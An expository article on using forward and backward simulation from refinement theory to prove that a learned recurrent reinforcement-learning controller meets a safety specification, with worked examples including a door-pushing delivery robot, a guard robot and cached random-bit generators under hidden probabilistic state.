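# Forward and backward simulation as a way to prove that a learned controller meets a safety specification

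## Learned controllers, specifications and refinement

In computer science, one program refines another when it can replace the other and preserve all its guarantees. Programmers have long used refinement to justify replacing a simple description of a component with a fast, complicated implementation. They usually prove it with a simulation, which consists of a relation between the internal states of the two components and a check that each step of one matches a step of the other. One can also ask whether a neural network trained by trial and error to act as a controller refines a specification, here a short program that permits exactly the behaviour someone considers safe. If it does, the network provides every guarantee that the specification provides.

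### Policies and their memory

A policy is a learned controller that maps what it has observed so far to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. In reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by rewarding good outcomes, the policy is usually a neural network. Testing covers only the situations tried, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that it cannot rule out failures under rare conditions. They classify formal verification methods partly by how far ahead they check. A step-wise method shows that the network picks no unsafe action on any input in a given set. Their example is a robot with a laser range sensor that must never choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor noise within a stated bound. A multi-step method checks whether any run of the robot in its surroundings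 can end in a collision. A policy can pass the step-wise check at every moment and still fail the multi-step one, because small errors compound.

The survey models a policy as a map from the state of the world to an action, but most real controllers never receive the state. The standard model for these controllers is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) defines in the usual way. A POMDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) for the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. It also has a set of observations and a rule O(o | s) for the probability of observing o in state s. The controller receives o instead of s, so it can base its actions only on the history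 of its observations and actions.

The useful part of that history fits into one object, the belief: the probability of each state, given everything observed and done so far. After action a and a new observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one,

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N,

where N is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that an optimal policy needs to know nothing else about the past.

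Suppose a delivery robot faces a door that is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, and its sensor is right 80% of the time, independently at each reading. One "unlocked" reading raises the robot's belief that the door is unlocked to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If the first reading is "locked" and the second "unlocked", the belief is 0.5. A policy that acts only on the latest reading must treat beliefs of 0.94 and 0.5 alike, because both sequences end in "unlocked". This is why a memoryless controller is "suboptimal in general" under partial observation (*Hidden States as Value Gradients*, 2026). The lack of memory affects safety as well as reward. A memoryless policy cannot follow a rule such as "push the door only after two 'unlocked' readings in a row" unless it never pushes.

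Computing an optimal policy exactly is hopeless in general: *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites a 1987 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of computer memory. Practitioners train a recurrent network instead. It carries a vector h from step to step and updates it with each observation:

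h′ = f(h, o),  a = g(h′).

Training fixes the functions f and g, and h starts from a fixed value h₀. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) describes the same scheme abstractly, as a function from an input and the old memory to an output and the new memory. Machine-learning papers call h the "hidden state", but "hidden" has a different and exact meaning in refinement theory, so "policy memory" is the safer term. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are not recurrent; they process a fixed window of past inputs, as *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes. They still fit the scheme if h stands for the contents of the window and f adds the newest input and drops the oldest.

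A safety proof should treat h only as a vector that f updates. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* reports that h is usually read as an encoded belief, with the network approximating the true belief, but the proof should not rely on that reading. In the experiments in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, some memory models assigned value to irrelevant parts of the history, enough to corrupt the policy's behavior.

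A finite-memory policy can be treated as memoryless by including its memory in the state, which enlarges the state space. A step-wise method can then take pairs (h, o) of memory value and observation as its inputs. But someone must still specify which values of h can occur with which observations, and that again depends on whole histories. Marzari and colleagues' comparison of tools lists two methods that accept recurrent networks and classes both as step-wise.

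### Permission, the resolver and refinement

A specification has to leave some choices open. The rule for the door permits the robot to push under certain conditions but does not require it to. Refinement theorists write such an open choice as P ⊓ Q, meaning "P or Q, unspecified which", and call it nondeterministic choice. Chen, McIver and Morgan (2025) distinguish two readings of it in *Forward and Backward Simulations for Partially Observable Probability*. In the first, the programmer chooses whether to build P or Q. In the second, a strategy that nobody knows in advance determines the choice while the program runs. On both readings either option is permitted, so a user can rely only on what holds whichever is chosen.

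The idea of a resolver makes "whichever way it goes" exact. A resolver is a hypothetical adversary that settles every open choice in the worst way, using only what it can see. In the model of Chen and colleagues, it knows the program's source code and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the variables it cannot see, much as the robot does with its door.

*A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, by McIver and Morgan, uses two small programs to contrast a choice left to the developer with a choice made by chance. The program "s := 0 ⊓ s := 1" allows either value, so "s := 1" may replace it. A program that sets s to 0 or 1 by a fair coin guarantees that s = 0 with probability 1/2, so "s := 1" may not replace it. A developer may therefore use a coin, even a biased one, to make a choice the program leaves open, but may not replace a coin with an open choice.

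Refinement, written P ⊑ Q and read "P is refined by Q", holds when replacing P with Q preserves every guarantee that P gave. If the resolver can see the whole state, refinement is equivalent to an inequality between expected scores. A scoring gives each final state a number that is zero or more, and a run that never ends scores zero. P ⊑ Q then means that, for every scoring and every starting state, the lowest expected score a resolver can force on Q is at least the lowest it can force on P. If safe final states score 1 and all others score 0, the expected score is the probability of ending safely, so if P ends safely with probability at least 0.99 against every resolver, Q does too. Removing a permitted option always gives a refinement (P ⊓ Q ⊑ P), and refining each of two consecutive steps refines the sequence.

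Refinement preserves only the guarantees that the chosen model records. McIver and Morgan remark that traditional refinement does not preserve speed. It does not preserve secrets either. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) discusses the "refinement paradox", in which a specification discloses nothing about a secret value but a legitimate refinement discloses all of it. Which replacements count as safe depends on what the resolver can see. Suppose b is a secret bit and the specification is "x := 0 ⊓ 1". If the resolver can see b, it may copy b into x, so "x := b" is a refinement. If b is a fair coin flip hidden from the resolver, the specification guarantees that x differs from b exactly half the time, however the resolver picks x. "x := b" breaks that guarantee, so it is no longer a refinement.

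### A policy as a datatype

A program calls a policy repeatedly, and the policy keeps private data between calls. In programming theory, such a component is called a datatype. *Data Refinement Refined*, by He, Hoare and Sanders, gave the definition in 1986 that the later work still follows. A datatype consists of private state, an initialisation that sets it up, operations that read and change it, and a finalisation that disposes of it. Chen and colleagues explicitly add shared state, which consists of variables that both the datatype and the calling program can read and write. These variables carry inputs in and results out.

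The surrounding program is whatever calls the operations. Formally it is a program with gaps where the operations go, and it may do anything it likes with its own variables between calls, but it can touch the private state only through the operations. Write 𝒫(OP) for a surrounding program 𝒫 with the operations OP in its gaps. The datatype (I′, OP′, F′) then data-refines (I, OP, F) when

I ; 𝒫(OP) ; F ⊑ I′ ; 𝒫(OP′) ; F′

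for every surrounding program 𝒫, where the semicolon means "and then".

Refinement must hold in every surrounding program, which is a strong requirement. In a seminar on their paper *Probabilistic Datatypes*, McIver, Chen and Morgan used a textbook example of Morgan's, a set to which the user can add elements without limit, implemented as an array with room for N of them. However large N is, some surrounding program adds N + 1 different elements, so the array does not refine the set. Morgan's repair is to change the specification so that an element can be added only when there is room for it. Recurrent policies have the same problem. A memory of 64 numbers of 32 bits each has at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ values. No policy with such a memory refines a specification that obliges the robot to push exactly when "unlocked" readings so far outnumber "locked" ones, because some run of readings is too long for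 the memory to keep the tally. This problem does not arise if the specification only permits the push and always allows waiting, because a policy that always waits needs no memory.

Checking all surrounding programs one by one is impossible, so forward and backward simulation replace that check with a few small refinements to prove, one for each operation, one for the beginning and one for the end.

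No published work appears to apply the rules of Chen and colleagues to a neural policy. The mapping below applies their definitions but is not one of their results. It uses the rule for the door as the specification, with a variable m that holds the previous reading.

| Part of the datatype | Specification (abstract) | Policy (concrete) |
|---|---|---|
| Private state | previous reading m | policy memory h |
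| Initialisation | m := none | h := h₀ |
| Operation "act" | if m and o are both "unlocked", a := push ⊓ wait; otherwise a := wait; then m := o | h := f(h, o); a := g(h) |
| Finalisation | discard m | discard h |
| Shared state | observation o, action a | observation o, action a |

The surrounding program consists of the environment, the robot's users and any attacker. It writes a reading into o, calls "act", reads a, and updates the state of the world. That state therefore belongs to the surrounding program, and the policy never accesses it.

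Multi-step methods, as Marzari and colleagues describe them, need the dynamics of the environment or a conservative approximation of them, and have to reason about the network and environment together. In a data refinement, by contrast, comparing the network with the specification does not involve T or O, because the comparison covers every surrounding program, including hostile ones. Only the small specification then needs to be analysed in the particular environment. However, the network has to match the specification on every observation it could be given, including ones no real sensor would produce.

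A completed proof would show that the policy is no worse than the specification, but not that the specification is wise. For example, the door rule permits a push after the sensor reports "locked" three times and then "unlocked" twice, even though the belief that the door is unlocked is only 0.2. A network that pushes in this case still refines the rule. A network that waits forever and delivers nothing also refines it. Where a specification leaves behaviour undefined, such as for a broken sensor, any behaviour refines it, because Chen and colleagues place the undefined program at the bottom of the refinement order.

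### Encapsulated and hidden

State can be private in two senses. It is encapsulated if the surrounding program can access it only through the datatype's operations, and hidden if the resolver has no access to it when making choices. Chen and colleagues call the two distinctions orthogonal.

An example from McIver and colleagues shows that encapsulating a variable is different from hiding it from the resolver, which settles a program's open choices. One datatype flips a fair coin whenever a caller asks for a flip. Another flips in advance, stores the result in a private variable c, returns it on request and then flips again for the next request. A user's program first picks v as heads or tails by open choice, then asks for a flip and stores it in g. With the first datatype, v and g agree with probability 1/2 because the coin is flipped after the choice. With the second, a resolver that can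 see c sets v to the opposite value every time, so the probability drops to 0, even though c is encapsulated and the user's program never reads or writes it. If c is hidden from the resolver, the probability returns to 1/2. A policy that draws its random numbers ahead of time and keeps them in memory is like the second datatype.

The converse also occurs, since the surrounding program may be able to change a shared variable that is hidden from the resolver. Chen and colleagues use such variables in their examples. For private state, however, they treat everything encapsulated as hidden unless the program leaks it, where a leak is any event that gives the resolver information about hidden state. They also use a single resolver for both sides of the boundary, so a leak inside the datatype can influence choices outside it. They concede that this is too restrictive to model a true programmer's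 choice. For a recurrent policy, encapsulation is easier to achieve than hiding, since it is enough that the interface allows h to be changed only by sending observations. If an engineer logs h at every step for debugging, h remains encapsulated but is no longer hidden from an attacker who can read the log.

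## Forward and backward simulation, and where the classical proof breaks

Every simulation proof needs a translation program, written rep, that turns the private state of one datatype into private state of the other. It cannot touch the variables that the datatype shares with its caller. In a forward simulation, rep turns abstract state into concrete state; in a backward simulation, it turns concrete state into abstract state. He and colleagues called them "downwards" and "upwards" simulations and gave three conditions for each. With I, OP and F for the parts of the specification and I′, OP′ and F′ for those of the implementation, the conditions are:

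| | Forward simulation | Backward simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | I ; rep ⊑ I′ | I ⊑ I′ ; rep |
| Each operation | OP ; rep ⊑ rep ; OP′ | rep ; OP ⊑ OP′ ; rep |
| Finalisation | F ⊑ rep ; F′ | rep ; F ⊑ F′ |

If we ignore probability for now and assume that every program finishes, P ⊑ Q just means that P can produce every result that Q can. The forward condition for an operation requires that, from any abstract state, every concrete state we can reach by translating first and then running OP′ is one we can also reach by running OP first and then translating.

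For example, the rule for the delivery robot's door stores the previous reading m and permits a push when both m and the new reading are "unlocked". An engineer might instead implement it with a counter k that goes up by one at each "unlocked" reading, stops at 2, and drops to 0 at any other reading. The robot pushes whenever k is 2. Let rep map m = "unlocked" to either k = 1 or k = 2, without specifying which, and every other m to k = 0. The following cases cover histories of every length. At the start, m is "none" and k is 0, which matches rep. If m is "unlocked" and the sensor reports "unlocked" again, k becomes or stays 2 and the robot pushes, which the rule permits. If k is 0, an "unlocked" reading takes it to 1 and the robot waits, which the rule always permits. After a "locked" reading, k is 0 and m is "locked", which also matches rep.

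A robot with k = 2 and m = "locked" would push too early at the next "unlocked" reading. The proof can ignore that combination because rep never pairs those two values. Older methods required a separate invariant (a statement that stays true throughout every run) to exclude such combinations, but He and colleagues include the invariant in the simulation. People still tend to prove invariants separately. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995) observe in *Forward and Backward Simulations* that actual verifications almost always begin with a collection of invariants.

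### Why the conditions suffice

The proof that these conditions imply data refinement goes by induction on the structure of the surrounding program 𝒫. For a forward simulation, the claim to prove is

𝒫(OP) ; rep ⊑ rep ; 𝒫(OP′).

It lets rep move from the end of the program to its beginning, and each abstract operation that rep passes becomes a concrete one. If 𝒫 is a single call, the claim is just the operation condition. If 𝒫 consists of two parts in sequence, rep passes the second part and then the first:

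𝒫₁(OP) ; 𝒫₂(OP) ; rep ⊑ 𝒫₁(OP) ; rep ; 𝒫₂(OP′) ⊑ rep ; 𝒫₁(OP′) ; 𝒫₂(OP′).

The condition of an if-statement depends only on variables that rep cannot change, so if the claim holds for each branch, it holds for the whole statement. A loop is the limit of its finite unrollings, and the claim carries over to the limit.

That leaves the caller's own code, a piece of program P that makes no calls and works only on the caller's variables and the shared ones. Here the induction needs

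P ; rep ⊑ rep ; P.

This case never comes up in the model of He and colleagues, because their programs have no basic steps other than the datatype's operations. Chen and colleagues allow callers to have code of their own, so they add a separate requirement for it. Without probability, the requirement is met because P and rep work on different variables, and running them in either order yields every combination of a result of P with a result of rep.

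Once the claim holds for all 𝒫, the other two conditions close the argument:

I ; 𝒫(OP) ; F ⊑ I ; 𝒫(OP) ; rep ; F′ ⊑ I ; rep ; 𝒫(OP′) ; F′ ⊑ I′ ; 𝒫(OP′) ; F′.

The finalisation condition introduces rep at the end, the induction moves it to the front, and the initialisation condition removes it. A backward simulation reverses the argument, so rep is introduced after the initialisation, moved to the end, and removed by the finalisation condition. In this direction, the caller's own code has to satisfy rep ; P ⊑ P ; rep.

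Backward simulation needs extra care with loops, and He and colleagues require its translation to be finitary, meaning that each concrete state may correspond to only finitely many abstract ones. An example from Lynch and Vaandrager shows why. One system ticks forever. Another starts at an arbitrary whole number and counts down to zero, ticking once per step. If each state of the first system is matched with every whole number, the backward check succeeds, because whatever number remains after a tick, the countdown could have held one more before it. But this only shows that every finite run of ticks has a matching countdown. Longer runs need larger starting numbers, so no single countdown matches the endless run.

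### Specifications that choose early

A forward simulation was enough for the door, but forward simulation fails when the specification makes a choice earlier than the implementation does. Suppose a robot may turn left or right at each junction. The specification stores the next turn in a private variable d, which it initialises with d := left ⊓ right. Its operation "turn" is a := d ; d := left ⊓ right. The implementation has no private variable, and its "turn" is a := left ⊓ right. A caller can observe any sequence of lefts and rights from either one, so the implementation refines the specification.

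No forward simulation can prove this. The first step, initialisation, gives d a value, so the simulation must pair the implementation's only state with at least one value of d, say "left". At the second step, the first turn, the implementation may go right, which the specification cannot match when d = left. Pairing the state with "right" fails in the same way, and pairing it with both values fails because every pair has to pass the check.

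A backward simulation works, with rep as the program d := left ⊓ right. For the operation, the condition compares

d := left ⊓ right ; a := d ; d := left ⊓ right

with

a := left ⊓ right ; d := left ⊓ right.

Both can end with any value of a and any value of d. The initialisation condition holds because its two sides are the same program, and the finalisation condition follows directly because the finalisation discards d.

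Lynch and Vaandrager define both kinds of simulation for automata instead of programs. In a forward simulation, the prover gets a concrete step and any abstract state that matches its start, and must find an abstract step from that state to one that matches its end. In a backward simulation, the prover gets a concrete step and any abstract state that matches its end, and must find an abstract step to that state from one that matches its start. In the junction example, a prover using backward simulation knows which way the robot turned and must supply the value of d that would have produced that turn.

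Backward simulations are harder to construct than forward ones. *Completeness of Logical Atomicity for Linearizability in Concurrent Separation Logic* (2026) notes that forward simulations are natural to construct in proof systems that follow the code step by step, and describes a way to avoid backward ones. The example is a queue that several processes use at once, where later events may determine which of two overlapping additions counts as first. The usual specification keeps the items in one definite order, so the order must be chosen before those events happen. Bouajjani and colleagues replaced it with a specification that records only a partial order of the additions. Queue implementations have forward simulations to this looser specification, and a single backward simulation, which doesn't need to be repeated, connects it to the usual one.

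Anyone who writes a safety rule for a policy can use the same remedy. In the door rule, the choice between pushing and waiting happens during the operation "act", and m contains no information about later decisions.

### Completeness, history and prophecy

He and colleagues also proved that the two kinds of simulation are complete together, meaning that whenever C refines A, a backward simulation followed by a forward one can show it. The proof constructs a datatype A* between A and C. The private state of A* is, roughly, the set of all states that A might have reached by now. A backward simulation connects A with A*, and because nothing in A* remains undecided, a forward simulation connects A* with C. For the junction robot, the set is always {left, right}, so A* has a single private state, just as the implementation does.

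If the specification has this form, forward simulation is enough. For transition systems, the condition given in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) is that what the caller can observe must determine the abstract state. The door rule satisfies it because m is always the last reading. Leaving probability aside, any controller that refines the door rule therefore has a forward simulation that proves it does. If a search for one fails, either the controller breaks the rule or the search was not thorough enough.

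A separate line of work approached the same problem with a simpler tool, the refinement mapping. This is a function that assigns one abstract state to each concrete state, so that every concrete step either corresponds to an abstract step or leaves the abstract state unchanged. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) describes three situations in which an implementation is correct but no such function exists.

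The specification may contain information that the implementation lacks. In their example, the specification has a three-bit clock but need only display the lowest bit. An implementation that alternates between 0 and 1 is correct, but nobody can compute a three-bit time from one bit. The specification may also choose too early, as at the junction. In their version, the specification picks ten values before showing any of them, while the implementation picks each value as it shows it. Finally, the specification may take more steps than the implementation. A specification that counts single seconds but displays only hours and minutes takes 59 internal steps between changes of the display, while an implementation that counts in tens of seconds takes five.

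In each case Abadi and Lamport add a variable to the implementation that does not affect its visible behaviour. A history variable records past events, so it can supply the missing bits of the clock. A prophecy variable holds a guess about future events. One form lets the ten values exist before the system displays them, and another adds idle steps to slow the implementation down. Lynch and Vaandrager showed that a forward simulation amounts to adding history information and then applying a refinement mapping, and that a backward simulation amounts to doing the same with prophecy information.

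Abadi and Lamport proved that, with both kinds of variable available, a correct implementation always has a refinement mapping under three hypotheses. The implementation's step-by-step rules must contain all of its safety requirements, with none left to a separate condition on whole runs. After any finite stretch of visible behaviour, the specification may have only finitely many possible internal states, which excludes the countdown that starts from an arbitrary number. And if a complete run breaks the specification, its visible part and some finite portion of the run must together be enough to show it. In a later note on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Lamport recalled a hunch that history and prophecy variables were all one needed, which was right apart from hypotheses he had not suspected.

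These hypotheses restrict little when the property to be proved is a safety property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Abadi and Lamport show that every safety property has a specification that meets the hypotheses, and conclude that refinement mappings can always prove safety if the specifications are suitably written. They could not reach the same conclusion for liveness.

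### Guarantees about sets of runs

So far, an implementation has counted as correct if the specification allows every one of its runs. But some guarantees, called hyperproperties, depend on the whole set of runs and can't be checked one run at a time. For example, to decide whether a robot's movements reveal a secret, we have to compare what it does when the secret is 0 with what it does when the secret is 1. Limits on probabilities, or on the average response time over all runs, are also hyperproperties.

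Ordinary refinement can fail to preserve properties that compare several runs, such as secrecy. Suppose the caller of the junction robot reads a secret bit after initialisation and before the first turn. The specification sets the direction d at initialisation, before anyone knows the secret, so the turn cannot depend on the secret. The implementation has not yet chosen a direction when the bit is read, so an adversary who has seen the bit can reveal it by making the robot turn left for 0 and right for 1. Ordinary refinement permits this because the specification allows each run on its own.

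Attiya and Enea found this kind of leak in a published algorithm for a stack shared by several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. To remove an item, a thread first reads how far the stack's array is filled and then searches downwards from there. Suppose the array holds a 0 with a 1 above it, and threads A and B have each read the fill level and paused. A third thread then reads a secret bit. The scheduler, which is the resolver here, decides which thread runs next, so it can wake either A or B first. Whichever wakes first takes the 1 and the other takes the 0, so the scheduler can make A's result equal the secret every time. No scheduler can do this with a stack that performs each operation in a single instant, even though the concurrent stack refines that stack.

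Attiya and Enea define a stronger relation, strong observational refinement, that rules this out. For every caller and every scheduler of the implementation, there must be a scheduler of the specification that produces the same set of observations. They prove that this relation holds if and only if a forward simulation exists. A forward simulation is sufficient because it selects each abstract step from what has happened so far, so a scheduler of the specification can imitate one of the implementation as the run unfolds. In a backward simulation, the right abstract step may depend on later events, which are not yet available to a scheduler. To prove that a forward simulation is also necessary, they construct a caller that outputs guesses about how the run can continue, which forces the specification's scheduler to match the implementation as the run proceeds.

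Their theorem allows only the caller to make random choices. The scheduler must determine every step the datatype takes. The theorem therefore does not cover a policy that samples its actions at random, though it places no limit on randomness in the environment.

The theorem also needed a correction. Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) gave a counterexample with infinite runs. Two threads each try to add to a shared number by reading it, trying to store the new value, and starting again if the attempt fails. In the low-level algorithm, a read by one thread makes the other thread's pending attempt fail, so a scheduler that keeps alternating the reads can stop both threads from ever finishing. In the specification, both additions always finish. A forward simulation still exists, because it can match each failed round with no abstract step.

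Derrick and colleagues repaired the rule with a progress condition. Whenever the implementation takes a step and the specification takes none, some measure of the implementation's state must decrease, and the measure must be one that cannot decrease forever. Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim (2022), in *Weak Progressive Forward Simulation is Necessary and Sufficient for Strong Observational Refinement*, showed that this condition is too strong, since a specification may itself allow endless internal activity. They waive the condition in those states, and the resulting simulation is equivalent to strong observational refinement. They also explain that Attiya and Enea's proof covers only finite runs, which limits it to hypersafety, roughly the hyperproperties that finitely many finite runs can refute. *Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications (Extended Version)* (2024) uses forward simulation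 in the same way and also considers only finite runs.

A recurrent policy performs a fixed amount of arithmetic at each call and then returns, so it cannot stall as the two threads do. For a deterministic policy and a safety rule, the finite version of the theorem already gives a good reason to prefer forward simulation, which preserves secrecy as well as permission.

### When chance and choice change places

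The induction assumed that the caller's own code can change places with rep. Once programs can flip coins, that assumption fails. Write y := coin for a program that sets y to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and compare

x := 0 ⊓ 1 ; y := coin

with

y := coin ; x := 0 ⊓ 1.

The two statements work on different variables, and all four combinations of x and y can occur in either order. But the order can change the probability that x and y are equal, which a caller may rely on. If the choice comes first, the resolver must set x before the coin is flipped, so Pr(x = y) is 1/2 whichever value it chooses. If the coin comes first, a resolver that can observe y can set x to the opposite value, which makes Pr(x = y) equal to 0.

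A resolver that chooses before the coin lands can limit the caller to the minimum of two averages, here min(½·1 + ½·0, ½·0 + ½·1) = ½, while one that chooses afterwards can limit the caller to the average of two minimums, ½·min(1, 0) + ½·min(0, 1) = 0. The average of the minimums is never larger than the minimum of the averages, because a resolver that chooses second can always ignore what it has seen. The program with the choice first therefore refines the program with the coin first, but not the reverse. Chen and colleagues point out that the argument has the same form as a known proof in category theory that probability and nondeterminism have no "distributive law", so the obstacle doesn't depend on the details of one programming language.

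The failure affects both kinds of simulation. A forward simulation needs P ; rep ⊑ rep ; P. If P is a free choice by the caller and rep flips a coin, this means that the program with the coin first refines the program with the choice first, which is false. A backward simulation needs rep ; P ⊑ P ; rep. If rep makes a free choice and P is the caller's coin flip, this is the same false claim.

The junction robot is an example where backward simulation fails. Its translation program, d := left ⊓ right, is a free choice. Suppose the caller initialises the robot, flips a coin to pick a side, and then asks for a turn. In the specification, d is set before the flip, so the robot turns to the side the coin picked with probability 1/2. In the implementation, a resolver that sees the coin can always send the robot the other way. All three backward conditions still hold, but the implementation no longer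 refines the specification.

Forward simulations remain sound, even when the resolver can see everything, as long as rep flips no coins. The caller's coin flips can then be swapped with rep in the permitted direction, and the caller's free choices don't break the proof because rep has no random outcome for the resolver to exploit. This follows from the definitions, but Chen and colleagues do not prove it as a theorem. It covers the door counter, whose translation program only chooses between k = 1 and k = 2. It also covers a policy that samples each action at the moment of the call, provided the specification merely permits those actions.

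### A random bit computed in advance

A forward simulation needs a coin in rep when the specification promises a probability and the implementation stores random values in its private state. The example that Chen and colleagues use is a generator of random bits, with s as the shared variable that carries the result. It is the coin flipped in advance, now as a pair of datatypes:

| Part of the datatype | Plain generator (abstract) | Cached generator (concrete) |
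|---|---|---|
| Private state | none | a bit b |
| Initialisation | do nothing | b := coin |
| Operation | s := coin | s := b ; b := coin |
| Finalisation | do nothing | discard b |

Programmers do this kind of thing all the time, to prepare a result before anyone asks for it. The natural translation program is rep = (b := coin), because at any moment between calls b is a fresh random bit. The initialisation condition compares b := coin with itself. For the operation, one side is

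s := coin ; b := coin

and the other is

b := coin ; s := b ; b := coin.

Both leave s and b as independent fair bits. The finalisation condition holds because flipping a coin and discarding it is the same as doing nothing. All three conditions hold with equality.

Yet data refinement fails if the resolver can see b. With the caller x := 0 ⊓ 1 ; OP ; y := s, replacing the plain generator lowers Pr(x = y) from 1/2 to 0, as before. The proof goes wrong at the single point where rep has to pass the caller's first statement, which requires

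x := 0 ⊓ 1 ; b := coin ⊑ b := coin ; x := 0 ⊓ 1.

Whether the cached generator is less safe depends on what the open choice x := 0 ⊓ 1 represents. If x is the move of an attacker who can read the generator's memory, the cached generator is less safe and nobody should make the replacement. But the choice may instead represent a decision that a programmer has not yet made. A programmer who can use the generator only through its operation cannot write code that sets x to the opposite of b. For that programmer the two generators behave identically, and a theory that classifies the cached one as unsafe is mistaken.

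The same question arises for policies. Programs usually obtain random numbers from a generator that computes its whole sequence from a starting value, the seed. A policy that keeps such a generator in its private state has in effect flipped all its coins before the first call. This makes no difference for the door rule. If every possible random number leads to a permitted action, rep can treat the seed as an open choice, and no coin is needed. It matters for a guard robot whose specification requires it to check each of two entrances with probability 1/2 every night. If the resolver, here an intruder choosing an entrance, can see the seed, the robot never catches anyone, and the classical model rejects every implementation that works this way. If the seed is secret, the intruder has to guess, and the robot may well meet its specification.

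To tell these cases apart, a model has to record both what the program does and what the resolver knows. The Markov decision process, the standard model for programs with both chance and open choice, cannot do this because its resolver always sees the whole state. Chen and colleagues therefore use partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which b can stay hidden from the resolver and the cached generator does refine the plain one.

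## The two simulation rules for hidden probabilistic state

Once b is hidden from the resolver, a proof has to track both what the program does to b and what the resolver can infer about it. At the ICTAC conference in November 2025, Chen and colleagues presented a theory that does this. They define a small programming language in which every leak is explicit and show how to calculate what a program guarantees when the resolver has only partial knowledge. They also identify conditions on the translation program rep under which the classical proof works again.

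### A language with explicit leaks

All variables in the language Kuifje⊓ are hidden from the resolver. When a program runs b := coin, the resolver has no access to the outcome, but it can infer from the source code that b is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The resolver can learn about the variables from print instructions and from control flow. The instruction `print f(x)` shows it the value of an expression, which may include random noise. It also sees which branch of an if-statement runs and how many times a loop repeats, so the way a programmer writes a policy can affect whether it reveals a secret. Suppose a policy pushes the door whenever some number h in its memory is positive. Writing it as `if h > 0 then a := push else a := wait` reveals to the resolver whether h is positive, while a single assignment `a := g(h)`, where g computes the same action, reveals nothing.

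Free choice, P ⊓ Q, works as before, except that the resolver must use its beliefs about the variables instead of their values. The instruction abort stands for a program that never finishes or whose behaviour is undefined, and assert g continues if g is true and aborts otherwise.

Removing a leak is always a refinement, so `print f(x)` ⊑ `skip`, where `skip` does nothing. Printing b twice is equivalent to printing it once. Printing the opposite of b is also equivalent to printing b, because a resolver that knows the code can convert one into the other. But printing two noisy readings of b, each with fresh noise, can reveal more than printing one.

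### Calculating a guarantee backwards

If a program's whole state is visible, we can calculate its guarantees by working backwards from the end. We start with a score for each final state, then score each initial state by the lowest expected final score that a resolver can force from there.

Suppose the guard robot has picked an entrance b to check, and an intruder then picks an entrance with x := 0 ⊓ 1. Write [x = b] for the scoring that is 1 if x = b and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability that the robot catches the intruder. If the intruder can see b, the initial score is 0 for either value of b. If b is hidden, the intruder has to make the same choice for both values of b. Choosing x = 0 leaves the scoring [b = 0], and choosing x = 1 leaves [b = 1]. The intruder's belief about b determines which scoring has the lower expected value, so we keep both and take the minimum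 only after averaging each over that belief. If b is a fair coin flip, both averages are 1/2, so the robot catches the intruder half the time.

Chen and colleagues call such a set of scorings a loss function, a name from Bayesian decision theory, where a statistician picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Here the resolver takes the statistician's role, and each scoring corresponds to one of its options. Formally, a loss function is a nonempty set that contains every mixture of its members and every scoring that is at least as high as some member in all states. Including these scorings never changes the lowest expected value, and it ensures that two sets with the same lowest expected value under every belief count as the same loss function. The set must also be Scott-compact, a technical condition that ensures, among other things, that a lowest expected value exists.

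To find the guarantee of a whole program, we start with a loss function E for the final states and carry it back through one instruction at a time:

| Program | Loss function before it, if E is the one after it |
|---|---|
| skip | E |
| abort | the scoring that is 0 everywhere |
| P ; Q | carry E back through Q, then through P |
| hidden assignment | replace each scoring in E by its expected value over the possible results of the assignment |
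| P ⊓ Q | the scorings obtained from P together with those obtained from Q, and their mixtures |
| print f(x) | multiply E by the probability of each output in turn, then add the results |
| if g then P else Q | g times the result for P, plus (1 − g) times the result for Q |
| while g do P | the sum of the results for every possible number of repetitions |

We add two loss functions by adding every member of one to every member of the other. The sum contains one scoring for each combination of options, so the resolver can respond differently to each possible observation.

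For a short example, suppose the intruder listens at the wall and can tell which entrance the robot will check, but is right only 80% of the time. The program is

b := coin ; print (b with probability 0.8, otherwise 1 − b) ; x := 0 ⊓ 1,

and the final scoring is [x = b]. Going back through the free choice gives {[b = 0], [b = 1]}. To go back through the print, we look at each output. The probability of output 0 is 0.8 if b = 0 and 0.2 if b = 1, so this output contributes {0.8·[b = 0], 0.2·[b = 1]}. Output 1 contributes {0.2·[b = 0], 0.8·[b = 1]}. Adding one member from each set gives four scorings, each of which corresponds to a strategy for the intruder:

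| Intruder's strategy | Scoring before the print | Expected value after b := coin |
|---|---|---|
| always go to entrance 0 | [b = 0] | 0.5 |
| always go to entrance 1 | [b = 1] | 0.5 |
| go where the robot seems to be | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| go where the robot does not seem to be | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The minimum is 0.2, so the noise at the wall lowers the robot's chance of catching the intruder from 0.5 to 0.2. Chen and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a program leaks the higher bit of a number from 0 to 3. Their calculation also ends with four scorings, one for each way of responding to the two possible outputs.

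P ⊑ Q now means that for every final loss function and every initial belief, Q's guarantee is at least P's. The loss function may also mention variables that neither program touches. This matters because the resolver can learn about b from another variable correlated with it.

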